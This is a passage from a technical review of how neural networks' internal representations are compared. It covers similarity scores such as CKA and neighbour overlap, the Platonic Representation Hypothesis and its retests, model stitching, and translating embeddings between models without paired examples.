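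Suppose a dog shares eight attributes with a wolf and one with a jellyfish, and that strengths can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, the inner product of two animals is roughly the sum, over their shared attributes, of the products of the strengths. That gives between 5.1 and 11.5 for the dog and wolf, and between 0.6 and 1.4 for the dog and jellyfish. Every such network places the dog nearer the wolf, although the exact similarities can vary by more than a factor of two. Neighbour overlap would therefore be high even if CKA were not. The theory guarantees less when two animals are about equally similar to the dog. A fox that shares seven attributes with the dog could easily be nearer to it than the wolf is in some networks and farther away in others.

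Three results support this theory. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a representation as a short list of active features, and these lists often agreed better between models than the original representations did. Centring the representations and scaling them to equal length consistently raised agreement. Language models also agreed more with text-embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison) about common words than about rare ones, as expected if noise shrinks with more training data. The first result is the most direct test of the theory, but the theory requires a more consistent improvement than the researchers found.

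A score can use sizes or only order, and it can independently compare either close neighbours or the whole arrangement. You et al. point out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in both respects, and they separate these two differences by adding a score based on the shortest tree of links that joins all the items.

### ReSi: six tests and no winner

The *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of the scores so far. It covers 24 scores, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

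Two of its six tests compare the networks' representations with their behaviour. The researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random choices, then checked whether pairs with less similar representations also differed more in accuracy, or in their answers to individual inputs.

The other four tests rely on how the researchers made the networks. They trained some groups on correct labels and others on partly or entirely random labels, which a network can only memorise. They gave other groups artificial clues that revealed the right answer with varying reliability, and trained further groups with different amounts of altered data. In each of these three tests, networks should be more similar to others in their own group than to those in different groups. The last test checks that neighbouring layers of a network are more similar than distant ones.

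These results are for ResNet18, an image classifier. The first two rows and the last row show correlations. In the other three rows, 1 means the score separated the groups perfectly. Guessing would give the share of pairs that belong to the same group, such as 0.44 for two groups of five.

| Test | Weighted CCA | Procrustes | RSA | CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
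| Difference in answers | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Artificial clues | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered training data | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Order of layers | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

Across all the tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 scores for language, but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was the best overall for images, and Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half.

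A test that is easy with one network can be hard with another. All five scores in the table separated the image classifiers with different artificial clues almost perfectly, but none exceeded 0.64 with BERT. On BERT's random labels, the best of the five reached only 0.59, while a crude statistic that compares how tightly each network's representations cluster around their average reached 0.96.

How researchers prepared the data mattered as much as which score they chose. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the researcher first scales the representations to the same overall size. On BERT's random labels, the version with scaling got 0.49 and the version without it got 0.86. Apparently the overall size of the activity helps to reveal how much BERT had memorised, and scaling removes that information.

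A ranking like this is only as reliable as its reference cases. Klabunde and colleagues checked that each group of networks behaved as intended, but networks that behave alike may still differ inside. They also compared only final hidden layers, except in the test of layer order. A more basic reason that no measure came out best is that memorising labels, relying on a clue and making the same mistakes are different properties, and one number need not track all three.

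*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) combines similarity scores into one fused score, which recovered known families of image models and known regions of the human visual cortex better than any single score did. However, a high fused score doesn't show which property the two systems share.

### What a score implies about decodable information

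An abstraction is useful to the rest of a network only if later layers can extract it. Harvey and colleagues connect the similarity scores to this requirement. Suppose each photograph in a set has a target value, such as how furry the animal is. A linear decoder estimates this value with a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. We can fit the best decoder to each network and measure how well the two networks' estimates agree.

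Harvey and colleagues prove that linear CKA is this agreement between decoders, averaged over random targets and scaled to run from 0 to 1, when the decoders are penalized for large weights. Penalizing the size of the decoders' output instead gives the average squared correlation from CCA. The weight penalty also explains why directions with large spread dominate CKA. Reading a direction with little spread takes large weights, so a penalized decoder hardly uses it.

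Procrustes distance is stricter. When it is small, the decoders must agree well on average. But two networks may support similar decoders and still have a large Procrustes distance if their differences are spread over many dimensions.

The random targets are a poor model of real abstractions because they assign every photograph an independent value, so a dog and a wolf are no more likely to get similar values than a dog and a jellyfish. A CKA score, whether high or low, therefore doesn't establish whether two networks agree about furriness. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixing the target in advance when there is a specific hypothesis to test, which is closer to testing whether two systems share a particular abstraction.

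### Scores and behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, asked which scores best predict whether networks behave alike. They compared 19 image models on 17 sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with inverted colours. For each model they trained a linear classifier on its representations to sort pictures into 16 categories. They then measured how similar each pair of models was in its probabilities, its correct answers and its mistakes, and correlated this with each similarity score:

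| Score | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.64 |
| RSA | 0.52 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.26 |
| CCA | 0.19 |

Linear predictivity, which is popular in neuroscience, measures how well weighted sums of one system's neurons predict each neuron of the other. It did badly when tested, partly because trained networks could predict the activity of untrained ones quite well. A high linear predictivity score between a network and a brain is therefore weak evidence that the two work alike.

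CKA's good result here is compatible with its poor result in Ding's deletion test, because Bo and colleagues compared whole models, which can differ in their largest directions, while Ding and colleagues removed the smallest directions from a single layer. The study of image models also included untrained versions of four designs. Some of the correlation with behaviour may therefore come from separating trained networks from untrained ones, which is an easy task and one that Procrustes distance did especially well.

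This study measured behaviour by the answers of a linear classifier that the researchers had added, but the network itself may not use everything the classifier can find. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne and colleagues (2024) therefore disabled groups of neurons and tested whether the scores tracked the resulting change in the network's own performance. Stitching, in which researchers feed one network's representation into the later layers of another, also tests whether a network can use a representation, which similarity scores alone don't show.

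## Image models and language models: the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its retests

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made the best-known comparison of networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text. They found that the better a language model predicts text, the more similar its representations are to those of image models. They proposed that networks of all kinds are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

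The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall and mistake them for reality. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and networks trained on either gradually come to represent the world that produces both. In 2026 four research groups re-examined the evidence, mostly with the same pictures and similar models, and each reached a different conclusion.

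### The 2024 test

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to an image model and the captions to a language model. They scored each pair of models by neighbour overlap, which here means the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. For each pair of models, they used the pair of layers with the highest score.

The researchers measured language ability by how few bits a model needs to encode each byte of new text. Neighbour overlap rose roughly linearly with this ability, and better image models also agreed more with language models. The highest scores came from CLIP, an image model that had already learned from language because it was trained to match pictures with captions. Its scores fell after further training to sort pictures into categories.

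Huh and colleagues separately compared 78 image models and found that those that could do many visual tasks resembled one another much more closely than the weak ones did.

The scores between images and text were low, however. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reran the test with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, and OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and got 0.135. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1), which is 10/1,023 or about 0.0098. The two models share neighbours about 14 times as often as expected by chance, but more than eight in ten of their neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether scores of this size mean weak agreement or strong agreement blurred by noise.

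### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues proposed three causes for the rise in overlap. The first is that every extra task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but one that must also name animals and judge distances has far fewer options. The second is capacity. Two small networks may learn different approximations to the best solution, while two large ones can both reach it. The third is that networks tend to find simple solutions, perhaps more so as they get larger. All three are plausible, but a rise in overlap doesn't show which of them caused it, or whether the cause is something else, such as shared training data.

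They also gave a mathematical argument for where convergence would end. It assumes a simplified world made of separate events, in which a camera turns each event into one picture and a writer turns it into one sentence. Each network learns by contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of things that occur close together in time and pushes others apart. Under ideal conditions, the inner product of two representations then becomes

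f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose the sea and gulls each appear in 1% of moments, and both appear in 0.5%. They occur together 50 times as often as they would if they were unrelated, so the logarithm is about 3.9. Replacing each event by its picture or its sentence changes none of these probabilities. The image network and the language network must therefore end up with the same table of inner products, apart from the constant.

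The conclusion follows only if pictures and sentences match one to one. A photograph of a street contains details that no caption mentions, and no photograph corresponds exactly to "nobody came". Huh and colleagues acknowledged that different senses may capture different information (touch conveys shape but not colour), which may limit convergence. The argument describes a limiting case, and experiments are needed to show how closely real networks approach it.

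### Does agreement point to a single reality?

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis. The modest one is that models come to share a statistical description of whatever produces their data, and the strong one is that they are uncovering the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues encourage the strong reading by comparing their idea to convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories get closer to the truth.

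Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores can't support the strong reading, because the scores don't establish what a representation is about. They rely on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog. That state also correlates with the pattern of light that dogs reflect, and a horse may trigger it on a dark night. Correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs, a pattern of light, or dogs and badly lit horses. The same question would remain open for two networks with identical tables of similarities.

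A common view in philosophy is that a representation's content depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it to do. Some versions require the function to come from evolution, which would rule out content in neural networks and in "Swampman", Donald Davidson's imaginary exact copy of a person, created by lightning striking a swamp. Nicholas Shea's version allows functions to arise through learning from success and failure, so a trained network's representations could have content. If Shea is right, researchers need to find out how later parts of a network use a representation, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

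*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but argues that they can't converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not itself a representation. This objection is weaker because the mathematical argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis identifies a particular table of numbers that the representations could approach.

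Koepke and colleagues prefer a different picture, from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that every animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's world consists of differences in warmth, and a bat's world consists of echoes. But both animals may live in the same wood, so different representations are compatible with a single reality. Two systems could also share a representation because they share a bias. The similarity tests therefore help show whether models agree, but they don't settle the metaphysical question.

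### How width and depth raise a score

Gröger and colleagues found that a network's width and depth can inflate similarity scores. More capable networks are usually wider and deeper, so a rise in similarity with capability might be an artefact of size.

The effect of width is easiest to see by writing CKA in terms of neurons instead of items. Let S(X, Y) be the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other, and let S(X, X) and S(Y, Y) be the same sums within each network. Then

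CKA = S(X, Y) / √(S(X, X) × S(Y, Y))

Suppose two unrelated networks each have 1,000 independent neurons with a variance of 1, and both are given 1,024 items. The squared covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other averages 1/1,023. There are a million such pairs, so S(X, Y) comes to about 978. Within one network, each neuron's covariance with itself is about 1, which contributes about 1,000 in total, and chance covariances between different neurons add about 977. CKA is therefore about 978/1,977, or 0.49, even though the networks are unrelated. The same calculation gives 0.09 for networks with 100 neurons and 0.80 for networks with 4,000.

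In real networks many neurons vary together, so the chance level is lower than this, but it still depends on the network. The problem remains when two networks are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with a fixed number of items, the networks' CKA approaches 1 as they get wider, however weak the similarity is. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on k and n.

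Depth matters because researchers usually report the score for the best pair of layers. A 12-layer image model and a 32-layer language model have 384 pairs. If the 384 scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average by luck alone, compared with about one for four pairs. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but more layers still mean a higher expected maximum.

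### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues corrected both effects by a procedure they call null calibration. They assigned the captions to the images at random, applied the same random assignment to every layer, and recorded the highest score over all pairs of layers. Shuffling destroys any real correspondence but leaves the width, the depth and the representations themselves unchanged. After several hundred shuffles, they took as a threshold τ the value that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

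s(calibrated) = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score remains 1.

They applied this to the Wikipedia images and captions with 12 language models and 17 image models, which makes 204 pairs. For each similarity score, they then calculated how strongly it correlated with the language model's ability:

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
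|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (a version with its own correction for chance) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (on fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but that there is little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same overall arrangement must also have the same neighbours. Tests with video and text gave the same pattern.

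All 204 pairs scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the table does not show that the overall arrangements are unrelated. Better language models still tended to score higher, though the correlation weakened to 0.45. The results also cover only language models from 2023 or earlier.

Gröger and colleagues also claimed that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how near they are. They tested this with a version of CKA that counts only extremely close items, and found no agreement beyond chance for most pairs of models. The raw scores were close to 1 for almost any two models, probably because hardly any items were close enough to each other to count. A test that compares so few items can't show much about distances, so the claim needed better evidence.

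### From a thousand items to 15 million

With only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car may have a bus and a motorcycle among its ten nearest neighbours because the collection contains nothing closer. The image model and the language model could then share those neighbours even if they organise cars quite differently. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle in the image model, and captions that mention the same make in the language model.

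Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items and searching for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA collapsed:

| Items searched | Neighbours compared | Overlap | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00000007 |

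Relative to chance, agreement on ten neighbours rose from about 14 times to about 12,000 times, so the two models clearly have something in common even here. But identical representations would score 1 at any collection size, and a score of 0.008 means that the models share about one neighbour in 125. When they still agreed on the single nearest neighbour, it was usually a near-duplicate that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

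A large collection might make agreement harder for any two models, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models of the same kind. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour 59 to 62% of the time at every collection size up to a million. For two sizes of DINOv2, the figure stayed between 35 and 45%. Over a range in which pairs of the same kind lost at most half of their overlap, the image-text pair lost about 98%. The collapse is therefore specific to comparisons between images and text. The choice of models doesn't explain it, because the overlap also fell with larger models and with models from other families.

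However, if the number of neighbours is always 1% of the collection, the overlap stays about the same from a thousand items to 15 million, where each item has 150,000 neighbours. The chance level also stays at 1%. The 2024 test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it in effect measured whether two models agree about the closest hundredth of a collection, or roughly whether they agree about broad kinds of thing.

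The link between language ability and agreement with DINOv2 also depends on k, the number of nearest neighbours compared. In a collection of a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 when k was 10, but they did when k was 10,000.

On this basis, Koepke and colleagues dispute the Aristotelian hypothesis. They argue that the "local" agreement that survived calibration was not very local, and that it and the weakened "global" agreement are two measurements of the same broad overlap.

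### Newer models and richer captions

The 2024 results suggested that stronger language models would keep moving towards image models. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, using the original 1,024 items and ten neighbours. They fitted a line to the older models and used it to predict the newer models' overlap from their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. The newer models' overlap had levelled off, and the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time, with an R² between −1.75 and −0.58 (guessing the average gives 0).

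When the researchers measured ability as in 2024, by prediction of text or common-sense completion of sentences, the old trend line still had some predictive value, with an R² of 0.49 and 0.30 respectively. The levelling-off is therefore clearest on tests of reasoning. The trend failed just as badly for models without extra training in reasoning, which suggests that the levelling-off is not simply due to such training raising scores without changing how models represent captions. All the comparisons used DINOv2 as the image model, so overlap might rise again if image models improved as well.

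The short Wikipedia captions might also have lowered the scores. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for the images. The longer descriptions raised the overlap, but it still fell as the collection grew.

Another difficulty is that a real image can fit many captions, and a caption can fit many images. Koepke and colleagues took images with 11 generated captions each and prompts with 12 generated images each. As they gradually added these extra items, overlap fell again. A picture's nearest neighbour was now often another picture generated from the same prompt, whereas the prompt's nearest neighbour had to be a different prompt. As they recognise, this fall reveals a defect in the test. Overlap depends partly on how many versions of each item a collection has, even if the models stay the same.

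### Agreement relative to the same-kind ceiling

A score of 0.135 is easier to interpret next to the score that two image models reach with each other. Koepke and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted into a thousand categories, using the long descriptions. Image and language models reached 51 to 58% of the ceiling set by pairs of image models when measured by RSA, which compares the order of all the distances, and 83 to 92% when measured by CKA.

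The researchers explained the gap by rebuilding each representation from its principal components, the directions along which it varies most. Agreement by RSA was highest, at 0.75, with only the first three components, and fell to 0.55 with all of them. CKA hardly changed, because those three components account for 80% of its total. The remaining components also carried information, since adding them kept improving each model's match with its own complete representation. The image model and the language model both use this finer structure, but they arrange it differently.

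Descriptions longer than about 100 to 250 words brought no further improvement, although language models reading the same descriptions agreed closely with one another at every length. Missing information in the captions therefore explains only part of the gap.

Koepke and colleagues summarise their results as agreement on broad categories and disagreement on the details within them, but their figures don't fit this summary neatly. When they compared only photographs within one category, RSA reached 77 to 85% of the ceiling, much closer than for the whole collection. Image and language models seem to agree fairly well about which photographs within a category are alike and which categories are alike, but less well when a single ordering of similarities has to cover both.

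### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ both in how much of the collection they cover and in whether they use distances. Either difference could explain why neighbour overlap kept its rise with ability after calibration while CKA largely lost it. To separate the two, You and colleagues compared minimum spanning trees, which cover the whole collection, and ignored the lengths of the links. A minimum spanning tree is like the cheapest road network connecting a group of towns. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common:

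overlap = |T(X) ∩ T(Y)| / (n − 1)

Suppose an image model's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat and cat to jellyfish, while a language model's tree links dog to wolf, dog to cat and cat to jellyfish. The trees share two of their three links, so their overlap is 0.67. Two unrelated trees of 1,024 items would share about 0.2% of their links.

You et al. used the same 204 pairs and calibration as Gröger. Every pair's trees overlapped more than chance would predict, and the overlap generally rose with model size. They concluded that the relations between items converge across the whole collection as well as among close neighbours.

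They then added distances gradually. Each shared neighbour or link counted for less if the two models disagreed about its length, according to the weight

w = exp(−|log d(X) − log d(Y)| / τ)

where d is the length relative to a typical long distance in the same model. Here τ sets the tolerance and has nothing to do with the threshold in calibration. If a link is twice as long in one model as in the other, its weight is 0.5 when τ is 1 and 0.001 when τ is 0.1.

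| τ | Share of neighbour overlap that remained | Share of tree overlap that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 6% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a smaller τ penalises any mismatch more. The first two rows are roughly what one would expect if the models' lengths for a shared link typically differed by 10 to 20%. That is fairly close agreement by everyday standards, but it may be less impressive in representations with thousands of dimensions, where most distances tend to be similar. More importantly, the rise with model size became flatter as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. This is better evidence than Gröger's that models converge more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

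### Most of the tree consists of nearest neighbours

Across the 204 pairs, tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues took this as a sign that convergence occurs at both scales, but Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the two scores largely measure the same thing.

A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. If the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf but a tree has no link between them, it must connect them by a longer route, which leaves the dog by a different link. Replacing that link with the one between dog and wolf would keep everything connected and make the tree shorter, so the tree was not the shortest.

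In the models that Shi and colleagues examined, links of this kind made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that an image model's tree shared with a language model's. Tree overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1. The links between separate clusters carry the information about the wider arrangement. In at least 93% of pairs, models shared more of these links than chance would predict, but it is still uncertain whether larger models share more of them. The evidence from You and colleagues for agreement beyond close neighbours holds up, but their evidence that this agreement grows is much weaker than it looked.

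### Ordering the tests by strength

Shi and colleagues argue that all four earlier studies, including the original, can be right about their measurements and still reach conflicting conclusions, because they set different standards for agreement. One standard is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. For exact agreement, the main standards are, from strongest to weakest:

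- the same distances between all items
- the same distances apart from overall scale, which guarantees a perfect CKA
- the same order of all distances, from the closest pair of items to the furthest
- the same nearest neighbours for every item, or the same minimum spanning tree

Neither of the two standards in the last line implies the other, so the standards can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Shi and colleagues describe them as a lattice, an order that can branch. The 2024 mathematical argument predicts agreement at the top of the lattice, but the evidence came from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

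Two models could have all distances in the same order and still fail a test based on CKA, if one stretched large distances more than the other. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified setting, where two networks learn the same co-occurrences by different contrastive methods. Such stretching would explain why neighbour overlap could rise with ability while CKA doesn't. But when they looked for it between real image and language models, it accounted for at most about 0.1% of the mismatch in distances, so the order seems to differ as well.

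They also think the collapse in large collections is at least partly a change of standard, because with k fixed at 10, a larger collection tests agreement at shorter distances. In their own experiment with 256 to 16,384 images, doubling the collection cut the overlap between image and language models by about a third. It cut the overlap between two image models by about 14% and hardly changed the overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting values. This largely supports Koepke's reading that images and text share less at fine scales. Overlaps from two studies are comparable only if k/n is about the same in both.

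### Can calibration remove a real trend?

The sharpest disagreement is between Shi and colleagues and Gröger's team, over whether the overall arrangement converges. Shi and colleagues calculate that the chance level of CKA for a pair of layers is

√(D(X) × D(Y)) / (n − 1)

where D is a layer's effective number of dimensions, which is high when activity is spread evenly over many directions. It varies from layer to layer. The calibration threshold is based on the highest score after shuffling, which tends to come from the layers with the most dimensions. The highest score before shuffling may come from completely different layers.

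Calibration can turn a rise in score into a fall. For example, a small language model might have a best raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.38. A larger model might have a best raw score of 0.60 but a calibrated score of only 0.27, because one layer with very many dimensions raises its threshold to 0.45. That layer may have had nothing to do with the best match.

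Shi and colleagues checked four families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with image models:

| Family | Raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. It persisted in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When the researchers chose the middle or last layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

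This shows that the calibration method can determine the answer, but the evidence for a real trend is also weak. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, and three models fall in perfect order by chance one time in six. Calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum should have avoided the problem, and Shi and colleagues predicted that it would preserve the trend for LLaMA-1, but the trend reversed again, to −0.88. The two teams also got different results with the version of CKA that has its own correction for chance. Calibration removed its trend in Gröger's test but barely changed it in Shi's, perhaps because Gröger's team pooled all the language models while Shi's looked within each family.

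Neighbour overlap also has a weakness, because its trend with model size can depend on how extreme activations are handled. Shi and colleagues had followed the 2024 procedure and limited these activations before comparing models. When they skipped this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00. There is good reason to limit extreme values, but a trend that reverses when one preparation step is skipped is not yet a firm finding about how models develop.

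### Where the dispute stands

No side disputes that separately trained image and language models agree far more than chance would predict, or that they agree most on broad groupings. None of the retests found that the distances between items match exactly across models. Raw CKA scores don't reliably show whether larger models agree more, because the score expected by chance varies with the network.

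The teams still disagree about whether the overall arrangement converges. Gröger and colleagues find little evidence that it does, You and colleagues think that its pattern of links does, and Shi and colleagues consider the question open. It is also unclear whether agreement between image and language models will keep growing. Koepke and colleagues ran the only large test on recent language models and found that agreement had mostly stopped growing, but they did not improve the image models at the same time.

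Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "convergence". Koepke and colleagues require models to agree on fine details. This is a fair test of the claim that all models approach one representation, but it is too strict for the claim that they share abstractions, because an abstraction leaves out most details. Two systems could both have the abstraction "car" and still disagree about which of a million cars is most like a given one. Agreement about the nearest 1% of a collection is more relevant to shared abstractions, and at that scale the models share only one or two neighbours in ten. A few broad distinctions, such as whether a picture shows a person, a building or a landscape, could produce an overlap that small, and neighbour overlap can't show which distinctions produced it.

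## Translating and swapping representations between models

Two networks can represent the same animals as similar even if neither could use the other's representations. A stricter test is to feed one network's representation into another and check whether the second still works.

### Stitching

In stitching, a researcher joins the early layers of one network (the sender) to the late layers of another (the receiver) through a small connector. For an input x, the combined network computes

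B(s(A(x)))

where A is the sender's early layers, s is the connector and B is the receiver's late layers. The researcher trains only s and leaves A and B as they were. The usual criterion for success is that the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver was on its own.

The two networks need a connector between them because the order of neurons in each is arbitrary. For image networks, researchers often use a connector that computes the same weighted sums at every position in the picture. It can rotate, stretch and mix the sending network's activity, but it can't combine information from different parts of the picture.

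Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 and, according to Koepke and colleagues, found that networks' early layers were more interchangeable than their later ones. Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak took up the method in 2021. According to *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025), Bansal's team argued that two networks of the same design with very different representations would fail the stitching test. Bansal's team also proposed the "Anna Karenina" hypothesis, that all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations.

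### How a connector can manufacture success

A sufficiently powerful connector could recognise dogs by itself and produce whatever activity makes the receiver answer "dog". The test would then succeed even if the sender contributed almost nothing. In *Model Stitching* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues reported that the late layers of one network could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. This is a warning sign because layers at such different depths should hold different information. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests repeating the test with an untrained sender to estimate how much the connector has learned by itself.

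Smith and colleagues showed that even a small connector can produce misleading results. They trained a receiver to recognise grey handwritten digits and a sender to recognise plain patches of colour. They then paired each digit with a colour and trained the connector on the patches alone. The combined network labelled 100% of the patches correctly, whichever layer they stitched at, compared with the receiver's 99% on its own digits. A red patch contains no information about the shape of a zero, so the sender could not have passed any to the receiver.

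The researchers then tried larger networks. In one test they replaced the sender with random numbers, picking a random point for each category and scattering examples around it. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Sender | Receiver | Stitched at the earliest point | Stitched just before the last layer | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | Photograph classifier | 5 | 100 | 76 |
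| Photograph classifier (10 categories) | Birdsong classifier (10 species) | 15 | 88 | 78 |
| Classifier trained on pictures with altered textures | Photograph classifier | 11 | 49 | 76 |

Smith and colleagues think the first two combinations succeeded because the sender's representations formed tight, separate clusters. A linear connector can move ten clusters in a space of many dimensions onto almost any other ten. Accuracy fell when they scattered the random examples more widely, which made the clusters harder to separate. They were also able to stitch a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so that it classified pictures of a seven as "eight".

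Success on a classification task may therefore mean only that the sender sorts its inputs into enough distinct groups. Success in early layers is somewhat better evidence, since random clusters failed there with the photograph classifier, but coloured patches succeeded with the digit classifier at every layer. Failure is also ambiguous, because training may have missed a suitable connector.

One response is to change the connector's training goal. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training the connector only on the final answers is too forgiving. Requiring it to reproduce the receiver's normal representation can be too strict, because the later layers may ignore some of the differences. As a compromise, the paper proposes that the combined network imitate the receiver's activity from the connector up to the next-to-last layer. The coloured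 patches would probably fail this test, since a red patch would have to produce the same detailed activity as a particular handwritten zero.

### Describing items by their similarity to anchors

Another approach does without a trained connector. Moschella and colleagues introduced it in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). The researcher chooses some items as anchors, shows them to both networks, and describes every other item by its similarity to each anchor:

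r(z) = [sim(z, a₁), sim(z, a₂), …, sim(z, aₖ)]

Here z is the item, the a's are the anchors, and sim is usually the angle-based cosine similarity.

For example, the first system in the opening section placed the dog at (4, 1), the wolf at (4, 2) and the jellyfish at (0, 5), and the second placed them at (1, −4), (2, −4) and (5, 0). If the dog and the jellyfish are the anchors, the wolf's relative representation is (0.98, 0.45) in both systems. A network trained on relative representations from one system can therefore use those from the other without further training.

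Comparing relative representations is a stricter test than stitching, because they match only if the angles in the two systems already match, whereas a trained connector can compensate for stretching. The method still requires paired inputs, since both systems must receive the same anchors.

### Matching by shape alone

Sometimes points can be identified even without anchors, from the distances between them alone. In the first system, the distances between the three animals are 1, 5 and 5.7. Suppose three unlabelled points from the second system are also 1, 5 and 5.7 apart. The two closest points must be the dog and the wolf, and the dog is the one further from the jellyfish.

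A translation found without paired examples is good evidence that two systems arrange their representations in similar ways. When a researcher fits a connector to paired examples, the pairs supply the correspondence, and a flexible connector can fit them whether or not the two arrangements are alike. Without pairs, the researcher has only the arrangements to match. The researcher can then check the translation against known pairs, and a translation between two unrelated arrangements would almost never pass.

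Matching can fail for at least three reasons: the shapes differ, they are too symmetrical (in an equilateral triangle, shape alone can't show which corner represents "dog"), or the search misses the right answer. The two sets of items must also be similar in kind, because a method that compares only shapes could wrongly match a cluster of football reports to a cluster of recipes.

### How vec2vec translates without pairs

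Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, applied this idea to text-embedding models, whose representation of a text is called an embedding. For each pair of models, they used the first to embed a million short passages from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, and the second to embed a different million. Their method, vec2vec, never receives embeddings of the same passage from both models.

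An embedding from the first model goes through an adapter, a small network that converts it to a shared space. A further network, common to both models, processes it there, and another adapter converts the result into an embedding of the second model's type. Translation in the opposite direction works the same way. Training imposes four requirements:

- Adversarial matching: other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to fool them. Discriminators do the same in the shared space, where embeddings from the two models should be indistinguishable.
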